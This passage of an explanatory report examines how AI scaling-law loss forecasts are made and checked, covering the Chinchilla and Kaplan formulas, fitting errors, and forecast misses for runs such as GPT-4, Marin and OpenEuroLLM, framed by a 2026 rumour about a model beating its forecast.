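# When a very large AI training run beats its scaling-law forecast: how to check the claim and what it would say about architecture

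## What scaling laws forecast, and what it means to beat the forecast

Scaling laws are curves that researchers fit to the results of small training runs and extend to forecast how well a much larger language model will predict text. They relate this performance to the size of the model, the amount of text it trains on and the computing power used in training. In March 2026 a rumour spread that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had finished its largest training run yet, for a model called Mythos, and that the result had far exceeded the scaling-law forecast.

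The claim that a run beat its forecast has a definite meaning only if someone recorded a number before the run, the result measures the same quantity, and we know how far such forecasts usually miss. Otherwise, the claim could describe several different events, some of them ordinary.

### The quantity that scaling laws forecast

Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of making a language model. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the actual next token.

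Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Passing one token through a standard model takes about two operations per parameter, and computing how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so a run takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

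Loss is the average error in predicting the next token, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Each token's error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average of these errors. The example below uses invented probabilities, and its byte counts include the space before each word.

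| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural log | Bytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| really | 1/20 | 2.996 | 7 |
| like | 1/4 | 1.386 | 5 |
| chocolate | 1/50 | 3.912 | 10 |

The logarithms add up to 8.294, and dividing by three tokens gives a loss of 2.76. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Cross-entropy loss and log-perplexity are other names for the same number. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 16, so the model was as unsure, on average, as if it were picking evenly among 16 tokens. Loss and perplexity always rank models in the same order, so OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), can treat them as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

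Pachocki also describes pre-training as the training of a compressor, which gives a second way to read the table. A good predictor can be used to store text in few bits, because likely tokens can have short codes. The total of 8.294 nats is about 12 bits, so a code built on these probabilities would need about 12 bits for 22 bytes of text, or 0.54 bits per byte.

Bits per byte matters because loss per token depends on how the developer splits up the text. Suppose another model's tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, breaks "chocolate" into two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/40 and 4/5. Their product is 1/50, the same as before, so the second model predicts the sentence no better than the first. But the same 8.294 nats are now spread over four tokens instead of three, so the loss per token drops from 2.76 to 2.07, while bits per byte stays at 0.54. Mowshowitz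 (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists this among the obvious problems with comparing per-token figures across developers, since tokenizers and datasets both affect them. Bits per byte fixes the tokenizer problem but still depends on the dataset, because some text is easier to predict.

Mowshowitz's other complaint is that loss covers only pre-training and leaves out post-training, the later stage that turns the pre-trained model into a useful assistant or agent.

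### The basic law

Scaling laws, in the definition that *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* gives, predict a target model's loss by extrapolating from models that are easier to train. The simplest version needs only the training compute, C:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−γ)

L is the loss, and E is the irreducible loss, the value L approaches as model size and data grow without limit. E is above zero because text is not fully predictable. Many words could reasonably follow "I really like", and no amount of training reveals which one the writer chose. A reader's comment on *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* connects E to the entropy of the dataset, the limit beyond which the data can't be compressed further.

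The rest of the formula, A·C^(−γ), is the excess loss, the part that more compute can still remove. A sets how large the excess is at a given starting point, and the scaling exponent, γ, sets how fast it shrinks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) derives this form from a fuller law that treats model size and data separately. The derivation relies on compute being proportional to parameters times tokens, and it assumes that the developer splits compute optimally between model size and data.

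In an invented example, E is 1.70 nats, A is 0.20, γ is 0.15, and compute is measured in units of 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP then has a loss of 1.90. Ten times the compute multiplies the excess over E by 10^(−0.15), about 0.71, and brings the loss to 1.84. Another factor of ten brings it to 1.80. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore halves the excess but lowers the reported loss by about 5%. Real exponents vary a good deal. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which uses the same formula to compare training datasets, allows exponents from 0.05 to 0.60.

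Excess loss plotted against compute on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope −γ, which makes the forecast possible. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the influence of scaling laws to the fact that they hold over many orders of magnitude, so a developer can forecast the loss of an expensive model from cheap ones.

The floor is easy to overlook, but it changes the forecast a lot. In the early fits that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, as reported in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, the whole loss falls as C^(−0.050), with no floor. Starting from the same 1.90, that law forecasts 1.69 at 10^26 FLOP and 1.51 at 10^27, well below the floor of the invented law. A run that reached 1.80 at 10^27 would be much worse than the Kaplan law forecasts but exactly what the invented law forecasts. A claim about what scaling laws predicted is therefore incomplete unless it specifies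 which law was used and which runs it was fitted to.

### Three baselines that people confuse

The strictest baseline is the developer's own loss forecast for the run. Marin, an open project for training language models, provided an example in spring 2026. Before launching a 10^23 FLOP run, the team registered a forecast loss of 2.252, and the actual loss was lower, as Liang reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026). Outsiders could check the claim because the compute, the forecast and its date were all public. Large commercial laboratories seldom publish any of these.

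A loss forecast depends on which training recipe the small runs used. A recipe is everything about a run except its size: architecture, data, optimizer and settings. If a laboratory fits its curve to an old recipe and then trains the big model with a better one, the loss will probably fall below the curve. This is ordinary progress, and small runs of the new recipe would have shown much of it beforehand. A loss below the new recipe's own curve is more surprising, because it means something happened at large scale that the small runs did not show.

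Forecasting downstream scores, which are results on tests of ability such as coding or mathematics, is different from forecasting loss. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, point out that scaling laws mostly predict next-token loss, while people compare models on tasks. Forecasters usually connect the two as *Blu-WERP* does, with one curve that predicts loss from compute and an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts accuracy from loss. Either curve can be wrong. A model can match its loss forecast to the third decimal and still score far above its forecast on a coding test because the second curve was wrong.

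Outsiders mostly have neither of these, so they use a trend line of capability over calendar time. They take a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, plot each model's score by release date, and extend the line. The chart leaves out compute, and its slope combines the effects of bigger budgets, better recipes and better post-training, at whatever rates these improved in the past.

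Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of the slope in ECI can be unrelated to loss, using reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models whose pre-trained versions had the same perplexity, ECI still rose 52% as fast as the trend for the best open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed laboratories. If a similar figure holds there, a model could jump well above the calendar trend with no improvement in loss.

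A bigger budget can do the same, as the invented law above shows. Suppose a laboratory trains one model a year.

- Its first run uses 10^25 FLOP and reaches a loss of 1.900.
- A year later it uses four times as much and reaches 1.862. Its score on a capability index goes up by 10 points, as it has with every earlier fourfold increase.
- In the third year it uses sixteen times as much as in the second, or 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The law gives 1.807, the laboratory writes that number down before the run, and the run reaches 1.807.

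Sixteen is two fourfold steps, so the index rises by 20 points. The loss exactly matches the laboratory's forecast, and the only change is how quickly the laboratory increased its compute. An observer who plots scores against dates expected a rise of 10 points, and could naturally conclude that the model broke the trend by making two years' progress in one. The invented pace of the early years is realistic. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold, although that spending covers much more than single training runs.

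Conversely, if a run beats its loss forecast but the laboratory spent less than usual on it, the released model may sit exactly on the calendar trend, and nobody outside the laboratory will notice anything unusual.

### When a gap counts as over-performance

Even an unbiased forecast has some error, so about half of all runs should beat it. A run therefore over-performs only if it beats the forecast by more than the normal error, which is how far forecasts made the same way have missed on runs not used in the fit.

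*Predict before you train* (2026) measured that error unusually cleanly, but for models of particle collisions, not text. Its fit used only runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP. The researchers then trained five more models, the largest with 113 times as much compute as any run in the fit, and compared predicted with measured loss. The average miss was 0.26% and the worst was 0.66%. If a language-model laboratory could forecast that accurately, then in the example above a loss of 1.80 against a forecast of 1.807 would be an ordinary miss of 0.4%. A loss of 1.77 would be 2% below the forecast, three times the worst miss, and would need explaining. The improvement would also be more significant than 2% suggests, because it would remove about a third of the remaining excess loss.

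Forecasts for text are probably not that good in general. *Small-Scale Experiments* says the promise of predictable results at large scale "proved difficult to keep", and cites a literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when built from small models. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) trace disagreements between studies to seemingly minor choices of equation, training setup and fitting method, each of which can change the law and therefore the forecast.

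Forecast errors can also be systematic. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026), a standard formula known as Chinchilla forecast too high a loss at the largest scale tested, about a billion parameters. Runs at that size would tend to "beat" the formula because of an error in its fit. For the same reason, the news that Marin's run finished under 2.252 does not yet establish over-performance. Establishing that requires knowing the margin and the usual size and direction of Marin's forecast errors.

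It makes sense to start by asking how the developer made the forecast and whether a poor fit could produce the gap. Past forecasts for other large runs show how much error is normal. If the gap is larger than that, the next step is to estimate how much extra compute the old recipe would have needed to close it, since a difference of 0.03 nats means little by itself. Whether users would notice the difference depends on how loss relates to test scores. It is worth asking about causes only after these checks, and the candidates include the data, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule as well as architecture. For most frontier models, outsiders have to do this without knowing the compute, and often without knowing the loss either.

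## How a forecast is made from small runs, and how it goes wrong

To forecast the loss of a large run, a developer trains dozens or hundreds of small models and looks for a pattern in their results. This involves many decisions about settings, bookkeeping and curve fitting, each of which can change the forecast. In the best-documented failure, a few such decisions led developers to build models several times too large for their compute. A smaller model with the same architecture then outperformed them.

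### From small runs to a curve

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues describe the procedure in unusual detail, using runs small enough for a university group to afford. They carried out the first five of these six steps.

1. Tune the settings at several small sizes. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size sets how many tokens feed into each update. The best values of both change with model size. The team searched for them on models of 5 to 108 million parameters, then fitted curves that gave the settings for larger ones.
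2. Train models of many sizes. The team used 16, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They measured the loss on text kept out of training whenever a run passed one of 12 compute budgets, each double the last.
3. Find the best size for each budget. At a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. A plot of loss against model size is therefore a valley, because small models lack capacity and large ones see too little text. The bottom of the valley is the compute-optimal size.
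4. Fit curves through the valley bottoms, one for the best size and one for the lowest loss at each budget.
5. Test the curves on a larger run that played no part in the fit. A model of 901 million parameters, with about three times the largest budget in the fit, reached a loss of 2.943, in line with the trend.
6. Extrapolate to the run that matters.

A threefold step is short compared with the step from a laboratory's test runs to its flagship model, which can be a hundredfold or more. Success over the shorter step therefore gives limited assurance about the longer one. The small runs and the tuning also used over four times as much compute as the test run. Forecasting saves money only when the final run is far larger than the small ones, which is also when the forecast is least reliable.

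### The Chinchilla formula

The formula that most forecasters use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. This team at DeepMind trained over 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and the formula took the name of the model they then built, Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The second term is a penalty for the model's limited size, and the third is for the limited amount of training. A and B set how large the penalties are, and α and β set how fast they shrink.

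The formula treats size and data separately, but a forecast usually starts from compute alone. To get from one to the other, take C = 6ND, so that D = C/(6N), and substitute:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size penalty falls and the data penalty rises. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that condition by N gives

α·(A/N^α) = β·(B/D^β)

At the compute-optimal point, then, the two penalties stand in a fixed ratio, β to α, whatever the budget. Solving for N and D gives

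N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Putting this N back into A/N^α shows that the size penalty shrinks as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The data penalty must shrink at the same rate, because the ratio is fixed. So the whole excess loss follows

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

This is the basic compute law, L = E + A·C^(−γ), with a different constant A and with γ = αβ/(α+β). If α and β are equal, model size and data each grow with the square root of compute, and γ is half of α.

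*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later refitted the formula and got E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) calculates that γ is 0.178 with these values, compared with 0.155 for the original fit. For a budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the refitted formula gives an optimum of about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, with a forecast loss of 1.974.

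### Choices that move the forecast

The first choice is how to fit the scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the compute-optimal split between model size and data in three ways. First, they took the lowest loss at each level of compute across all their training curves. This gets many data points out of each run, but a mid-run loss is a fair measure only if the learning rate has already come down. Second, they compared models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss. This requires few assumptions about the shape of the loss surface, but it gives no forecast for models away from the optimum. Developers often want those forecasts because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Third, they fitted the whole formula to all the final losses at once. This gives a forecast for any combination of size and data, but it depends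 heavily on the equation and the numerical fitting.

The numerical fitting failed. The team's first two methods showed the optimal model size growing as C^0.50 and C^0.49, but the full formula gave C^0.46, with an interval of only 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that such a narrow interval would require about 600,000 training runs, when the team had probably made fewer than 500. They recovered 240 data points from the colours in a published chart, with a precision of about 0.01 in loss, and fitted the formula again. One of the original paper's lead authors then confirmed that the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. The faulty fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20, which agrees with the first two methods.

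Rounding caused a separate error. The paper printed β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file has 0.2849. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens, the rounded value raises the data penalty by about 13%, or about 0.04 nats. Anyone who used the printed formula would have found models trained on that much data beating the forecast by roughly 0.04 nats because of the rounding alone.

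The forecast also depends on the form of the curve. Leaving out the floor E simplifies the fit, and the simpler curve may still fit a range of small models well because their losses are all far above the floor. Pearce and Song still recommend including E. Adding the two penalties together makes a less obvious assumption, that doubling the training data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one.

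Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption at Meta and found that it fails: increasing size and data together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They added one number, k, to the formula:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

This is the Chinchilla formula when k = 1, but for any other k the benefit of more data depends on model size. To compare the two formulas, they took 404 runs from an earlier project called Farseer, with up to 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP each, and grouped them by their ratio of tokens to parameters. In each of the 14 groups, they held out the eight runs with the most compute, 112 in all, and fitted each formula to the runs with less compute.

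| Formula | Fitted numbers | Average error on the 112 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 2.34% |
| Separate compute law for each ratio | 3 per ratio | 0.99% |
| Farseer | 9 | 0.80% |
| Skaling | 6 | 0.60% |

With the same data and fitting program, the new formula's error is 3.9 times lower than the Chinchilla formula's. The advantage is less certain far beyond the fitted range. On seven Farseer runs well outside that range, the average error was 2.31% with the new formula and 2.46% with the Chinchilla formula. On the team's own runs the gap was much larger, 0.70% against 5.17%, but that test had only three runs. On the original Chinchilla data, the two formulas did about equally well. Near the usual ratio of 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, a separate compute law for each ratio had an error of 0.77%, compared with 0.88% for the new formula and 3.47% for the Chinchilla formula. A developer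 who always trains at one ratio may not need the more general formula.

The Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation among Farseer runs inside the range but was still inaccurate at the edges. A chart of points lying on a line is therefore weak evidence for a forecast, and held-out runs with more compute are much better evidence.

Forecasters also choose which runs to leave out. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) excluded single-layer models, which formed a visible lump on the curve. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped five runs with very few tokens for their size, some with losses up to 70% above those of comparable runs. Hoffmann and colleagues kept their outliers but fitted their curve with the Huber loss, which gives large misses less weight. When they gave those misses more weight, the fit followed the small runs too closely and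 predicted the larger held-out runs poorly.

A tiny or badly unbalanced model can be left out of the fit because it has little in common with the run being forecast. But a forecaster who decides what to exclude after seeing the results can choose the answer they prefer. It helps to report the fit with and without the excluded runs. Besiroglu and colleagues did this with five runs when they tested the original fit, and they rejected it either way.

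How well a set of small runs predicts larger ones also depends on the formula fitted to them. Videau and colleagues tried fitting only the low-compute edges of their grid, meaning the smallest models on every amount of data and every size of model on the least data. For the Farseer runs, this cut the compute for fitting about tenfold. The error on the seven distant runs was then 1.51% with their formula and 9.82% with the Chinchilla formula.

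### How the error grows with distance

If a fitted exponent is wrong by 0.01, the forecast of excess loss is off by about 2% after a tenfold extrapolation and about 7% after a thousandfold one. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, describe this as uncertainty that grows with the logarithm of the extrapolation distance. They add that uncertainty about the floor is tied to uncertainty about the other fitted numbers.

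The tie is easiest to see by comparing two fits. A low floor with a slow decline and a high floor with a fast decline can look almost the same over a limited range, because in both cases the curve passes through the same points. They separate later. The original Chinchilla fit has a floor of 1.693 and an exponent of 0.155, while the refit has 1.817 and 0.178. Putting both sets of values into the formula gives these compute-optimal losses:

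| Training compute (FLOP) | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.295 | 2.306 |
| 5.76 × 10^23 | 1.918 | 1.974 |
| 10^27 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

The original fit and the refit differ by only 0.01 nats at 10^21 FLOP, within the range of the small runs, but by more than 0.09 at 10^27. A run at 10^27 FLOP with a loss of 1.81 would be worse than the forecast from the original fit and clearly better than the forecast from the refit, although both fits describe the same family of small models.

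The refit is also uncertain. Its floor has a standard error of 0.03 nats, and it forecasts a loss only 0.04 nats above that floor at 10^27 FLOP. Most of the forecast at that scale is therefore the floor, which the small runs measure only indirectly.

Changing the formula can move the floor much further than that. On their own runs, Videau and colleagues got a floor of 1.75 with the Chinchilla formula and 1.14 with theirs. They do not claim to have found the true floor. None of their runs came close enough to it, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it more compute could remove. This also makes it harder to convert a gap in loss into an amount of compute, because the conversion depends on how far the loss is above the floor.

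The underlying pattern may change with scale too. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of their compute range and got different slopes, but left this curvature out of their forecast. Their largest fixed compute budget was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and the run they planned was about 190 times as large.

### The law that Chinchilla beat

Developers planned that run by following advice from OpenAI. Kaplan and colleagues had trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that, as compute C increases, the optimal model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use not quite twice as much text.

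The law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to Porian and colleagues. By early 2022, models had grown from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to 280 billion in DeepMind's Gopher and 530 billion in another model, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Over a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.73 implies a model about 155 times larger, while an exponent of 0.50 implies one about 32 times larger.

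Kaplan and colleagues had warned that their laws could not hold indefinitely, because their law for loss against compute would eventually contradict their law for loss against data. They estimated that this would happen at about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. Gopher, whose developers relied on the compute law, used 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, which is already within that range.

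Hoffmann and colleagues' small runs suggested that a model trained with Gopher's compute budget should have 40 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of text datasets. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%. The team put more weight on the MMLU result because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include the Pile's test passages.

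Kaplan and colleagues also had a formula for size and data together, [(N_c/N)^0.8 + D_c/D]^0.095, with N_c = 8.8 × 10^13 and D_c = 5.4 × 10^13. To show where the difference came from, the table gives the results of this formula and the refitted Chinchilla formula for both models.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
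| Size penalty, refitted Chinchilla formula | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Data penalty, refitted Chinchilla formula | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total loss, refitted Chinchilla formula | 2.000 | 1.974 |
| Total loss, Kaplan formula | 1.71 | 1.74 |

The two formulas were fitted to different text with different tokenizers, so only comparisons within a row make sense. Gopher had a small size penalty and a large data penalty. Chinchilla's size penalty was a little larger, but its data penalty was smaller by a greater amount. The Kaplan formula predicts that Gopher would do better. Someone who trusted it would have seen Chinchilla beat its forecast and could easily have suspected a secret improvement in architecture, when in fact the formula was wrong.

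Chinchilla kept Gopher's architecture, but Hoffmann and colleagues also switched to a better optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters), stored a more precise copy of the parameters, modified the tokenizer and adjusted the mix of data. The first two changes alone clearly lowered the loss of a model with 680 million parameters, so some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher must come from them. A smaller experiment is better evidence for the effect of model size. With 10^21 FLOP each and the same learning rate and batch size, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, beat one with 4.74 billion, close to the optimal size under the Kaplan law.

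### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind blamed the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during a run, and the final stretch at a low rate reduces the loss. The OpenAI team had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all its runs. When it measured losses much earlier than that, the learning rate was still high, so training on less data looked worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a schedule much too long for the run raises the loss, but they did not show that this changes the exponent.

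Porian and colleagues tested the explanation by recreating the Kaplan result and then correcting one thing at a time. They got these exponents for optimal model size on a dataset of web text.

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan procedure | 0.835 |
| Also count the compute of the last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 |
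| Tune the optimizer at each size, with no decay | 0.497 |

The first row should be compared with 0.88, the OpenAI team's exponent before they adjusted for batch size and got 0.73.

Counting the last layer made the biggest difference. This layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every possible token, and the OpenAI team had left it out of their compute figures. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but it excluded about 90% of the compute in the smallest models that Porian and colleagues trained.

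The warmup is the opening period of training, in which the learning rate rises from zero. The OpenAI team gave every model the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the ideal training run for some small models. These models needed extra tokens to get past the warmup, so at small budgets the best choice seemed to be a smaller model trained on more text. This made the optimal model size appear to grow faster with compute than it really did.

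The fixed batch size caused a similar problem, because at about half a million tokens per update, small models made only a few hundred updates. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, which was the DeepMind team's favoured explanation, moved the exponent by only 0.03. The last row reaches the Chinchilla value with a constant learning rate, which is strong evidence that decay was not the main cause.

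Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion by calculation. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula, which counts all parameters, was true and worked out what the OpenAI team would have seen. That team had excluded embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary and make up half of a model with about 20 million parameters but a negligible part of a very large one. When Pearce and Song excluded them too and simulated models as small as those in the OpenAI study, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. In a check on real but tiny models, changing only how parameters were counted moved the exponent from 0.49 to 0.74.

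Pearce and Song call the way parameters were counted the primary cause. Porian and colleagues find that it explains less than half of the gap, but they start from the unadjusted figure of 0.88, whereas Pearce and Song start from 0.73. Both groups agree that the disagreement came from the small models and would have faded at larger scale.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested how errors in parameter counts affect the fit. They found three possible readings of the counts in the Chinchilla paper, up to 15.2% apart, and the choice among them barely affected the fit. Miscounting every model by the same percentage only rescales A. Shifting every count by the same number of parameters is worse, because it changes the counts of small models by a much larger percentage than those of large ones, which bends the curve. As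 they varied the shift from about −40 million to +40 million, α rose from 0.199 to 0.481 and the floor rose from 1.565 to 1.897.

These errors were hard to spot from the loss curve. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, the Kaplan procedure raised the loss of small models through poor training settings and undercounted their compute by leaving a layer out of the count. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the curve of loss against compute ended up close to the corrected one. A developer could have checked the loss forecast, found it accurate, and still built a model of the wrong size.

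Errors in small runs can push a forecast in either direction. Long warmups and oversized batches raised the loss of the smallest models by up to 0.5 nats each and hardly affected the larger ones. If nothing offsets this, the fitted curve is too steep, so the forecast loss for a big run is too low and the run seems to fall short. Porian and colleagues also found that the benefit of learning-rate decay grows with compute, so a developer who saves money by training the small models at a constant learning rate, and then uses decay in the big run, should expect to beat the forecast.

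## How close loss forecasts have come in larger runs

Comparing a larger run's forecast loss with its measured loss shows the combined effect of these errors, but few developers have published both numbers. The best forecasts missed by less than 1%. However, the language-model tests behind that figure mostly involve short extrapolations, and OpenAI published no percentage error for the longest extrapolation, to GPT-4.

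In the table, the ratio is the target's compute divided by that of the largest run in the fit.

| Run | Largest compute in the fit (FLOP) | Compute of the target (FLOP) | Ratio | Miss, as a share of the loss | When the forecast became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | At most 1/10,000 of the target | Undisclosed | At least 10,000 | No figure published | After the run |
| Marin (2026) | – | 10^23 | – | Loss came in below the forecast of 2.252 | Before the run |
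| OpenEuroLLM, 1.7 billion parameters (2026) | About 1.8 × 10^21 | About 3.1 × 10^21 | 1.7 | About 0.25% or 0.8%, depending on the formula | After the run |
| Particle physics, five models (2026) | 3 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^19 to 3.4 × 10^20 | 5 to 113 | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at worst | After the runs |

### GPT-4's missing number

OpenAI described its forecast of GPT-4's loss in the model's 2023 technical report. The company fitted the basic law, including the floor, to smaller models trained in the same way, each using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using any partial results. It measured the loss on internal code kept out of the training data.

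OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's loss with high accuracy and showed the result as a point on the forecast curve, but it did not give a number for either the forecast or the measured loss. The chart's vertical axis spans several bits per word, so the marker could hide a miss of 1 or 2%.

Even so, the law could be moderately wrong. Over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, an error of 0.01 in the exponent changes the predicted excess loss by about 10%. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the excess at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP is 0.157 nats, so a 10% error is about 0.015 nats, or 0.8% of the total loss, which is too small to see on the chart. GPT-4 is good evidence that a forecast can be close after four orders of magnitude, but it isn't enough to estimate an error band.

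### A short step in language

OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models, published its results in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026). The team trained models of six sizes, from 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens. They fitted the scaling law to the five smaller sizes, then used it to forecast the loss of the largest for several amounts of training text.

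The root-mean-square miss, an average that gives large misses more weight, was 0.0174 with the Chinchilla formula and 0.0056 with the newer formula from *Skaling*. The newer formula predicts that the 1.7-billion-parameter model will have a loss of about 2.5 after 6 billion tokens and 2.1 after 300 billion, so the miss is about 0.8% of the loss with the Chinchilla formula and 0.25% with the newer one.

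The Chinchilla formula's errors showed the weakness that Videau and colleagues had found, which is that it doesn't account for extra data helping large models more than small ones. A developer who uses the formula to forecast the loss of a large model trained on a lot of text should therefore expect the actual loss to be slightly lower than the forecast.

Forecasting a flagship run is harder than this test. The held-out model has only 1.7 times as many parameters as the next largest, so it uses only 1.7 times as much compute on the same amount of text. Ajroldi and colleagues say their laws extrapolate successfully over roughly an order of magnitude, but they leave open whether the laws hold at substantially larger scales.

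The other difference is the tuning. The team trained the held-out model with many combinations of learning rate and batch size, and compared the forecast with the best result. A developer with the budget for one large run has to choose these settings in advance. When the team predicted the best settings for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they missed the learning rate by 37% on average and the batch size by 22%.

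Such mistakes probably raise the loss only slightly at large scale. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings brought a model with 4 million parameters within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million. But the mistakes can only raise the loss, so if the small runs had the best possible settings and the big run has only good ones, the big run will tend to finish slightly above its forecast.

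### A longer step outside language

The forecasts in *Predict before you train* extrapolate much further. Its models are transformers, like most language models, but they are trained to classify jets (sprays of particles from collisions) into 210 categories. The loss is their average classification error.

| Parameters | Compute relative to the largest run in the fit | Forecast loss | Measured loss | Result |
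|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5 times | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | 0.66% worse than forecast |
| 35 million | 10 times | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | 0.34% better |
| 67 million | 19 times | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | 0.04% better |
| 126 million | 37 times | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | 0.02% worse |
| 397 million | 113 times | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | 0.22% worse |

Across these models, the forecast error does not grow with the distance extrapolated, and it is largest for the model closest in scale to the fitted runs. Two models beat the forecast and three fell short, so the errors don't consistently go in one direction. Five models are too few to rule out a slow drift, but there is no sign of one.

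The percentages make the forecast look better than it was, because the loss changes so little. Between the smallest and largest of these five models, compute rose about 24-fold and loss fell by only 3.5%. A forecast of no improvement over that range would have missed the largest model's loss by less than 4%. It is fairer to compare the average miss, 0.002, with the total fall in loss, 0.028. The miss is about 7% of the improvement, which is still a good result. The same caution applies to language models. In the invented law from the start of the report, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 5%, so a forecast "within 5%" would be worthless.

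Like Videau and colleagues, the physicists couldn't determine the irreducible loss, because values from 0 to about 0.2 fitted their small runs almost equally well.

The runs in the fit made less than one pass over the billion or so jets in the training data, while the five larger models made about 2.8 passes. This repetition made the test harder, but the forecast held even though it did not distinguish new jets from repeated ones. However, the team measured smoothed training loss. During later passes, some of that loss may come from jets the model has already seen, which could make the larger models look slightly better than they are.

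Loss is also easier to forecast for jets than for text, because simulators can produce jets in almost unlimited numbers by a known process, and the whole project used a single dataset. Developers of language models mix hundreds of sources of varying quality, run out of the best ones and have to repeat them.

### When the small runs gave the wrong answer

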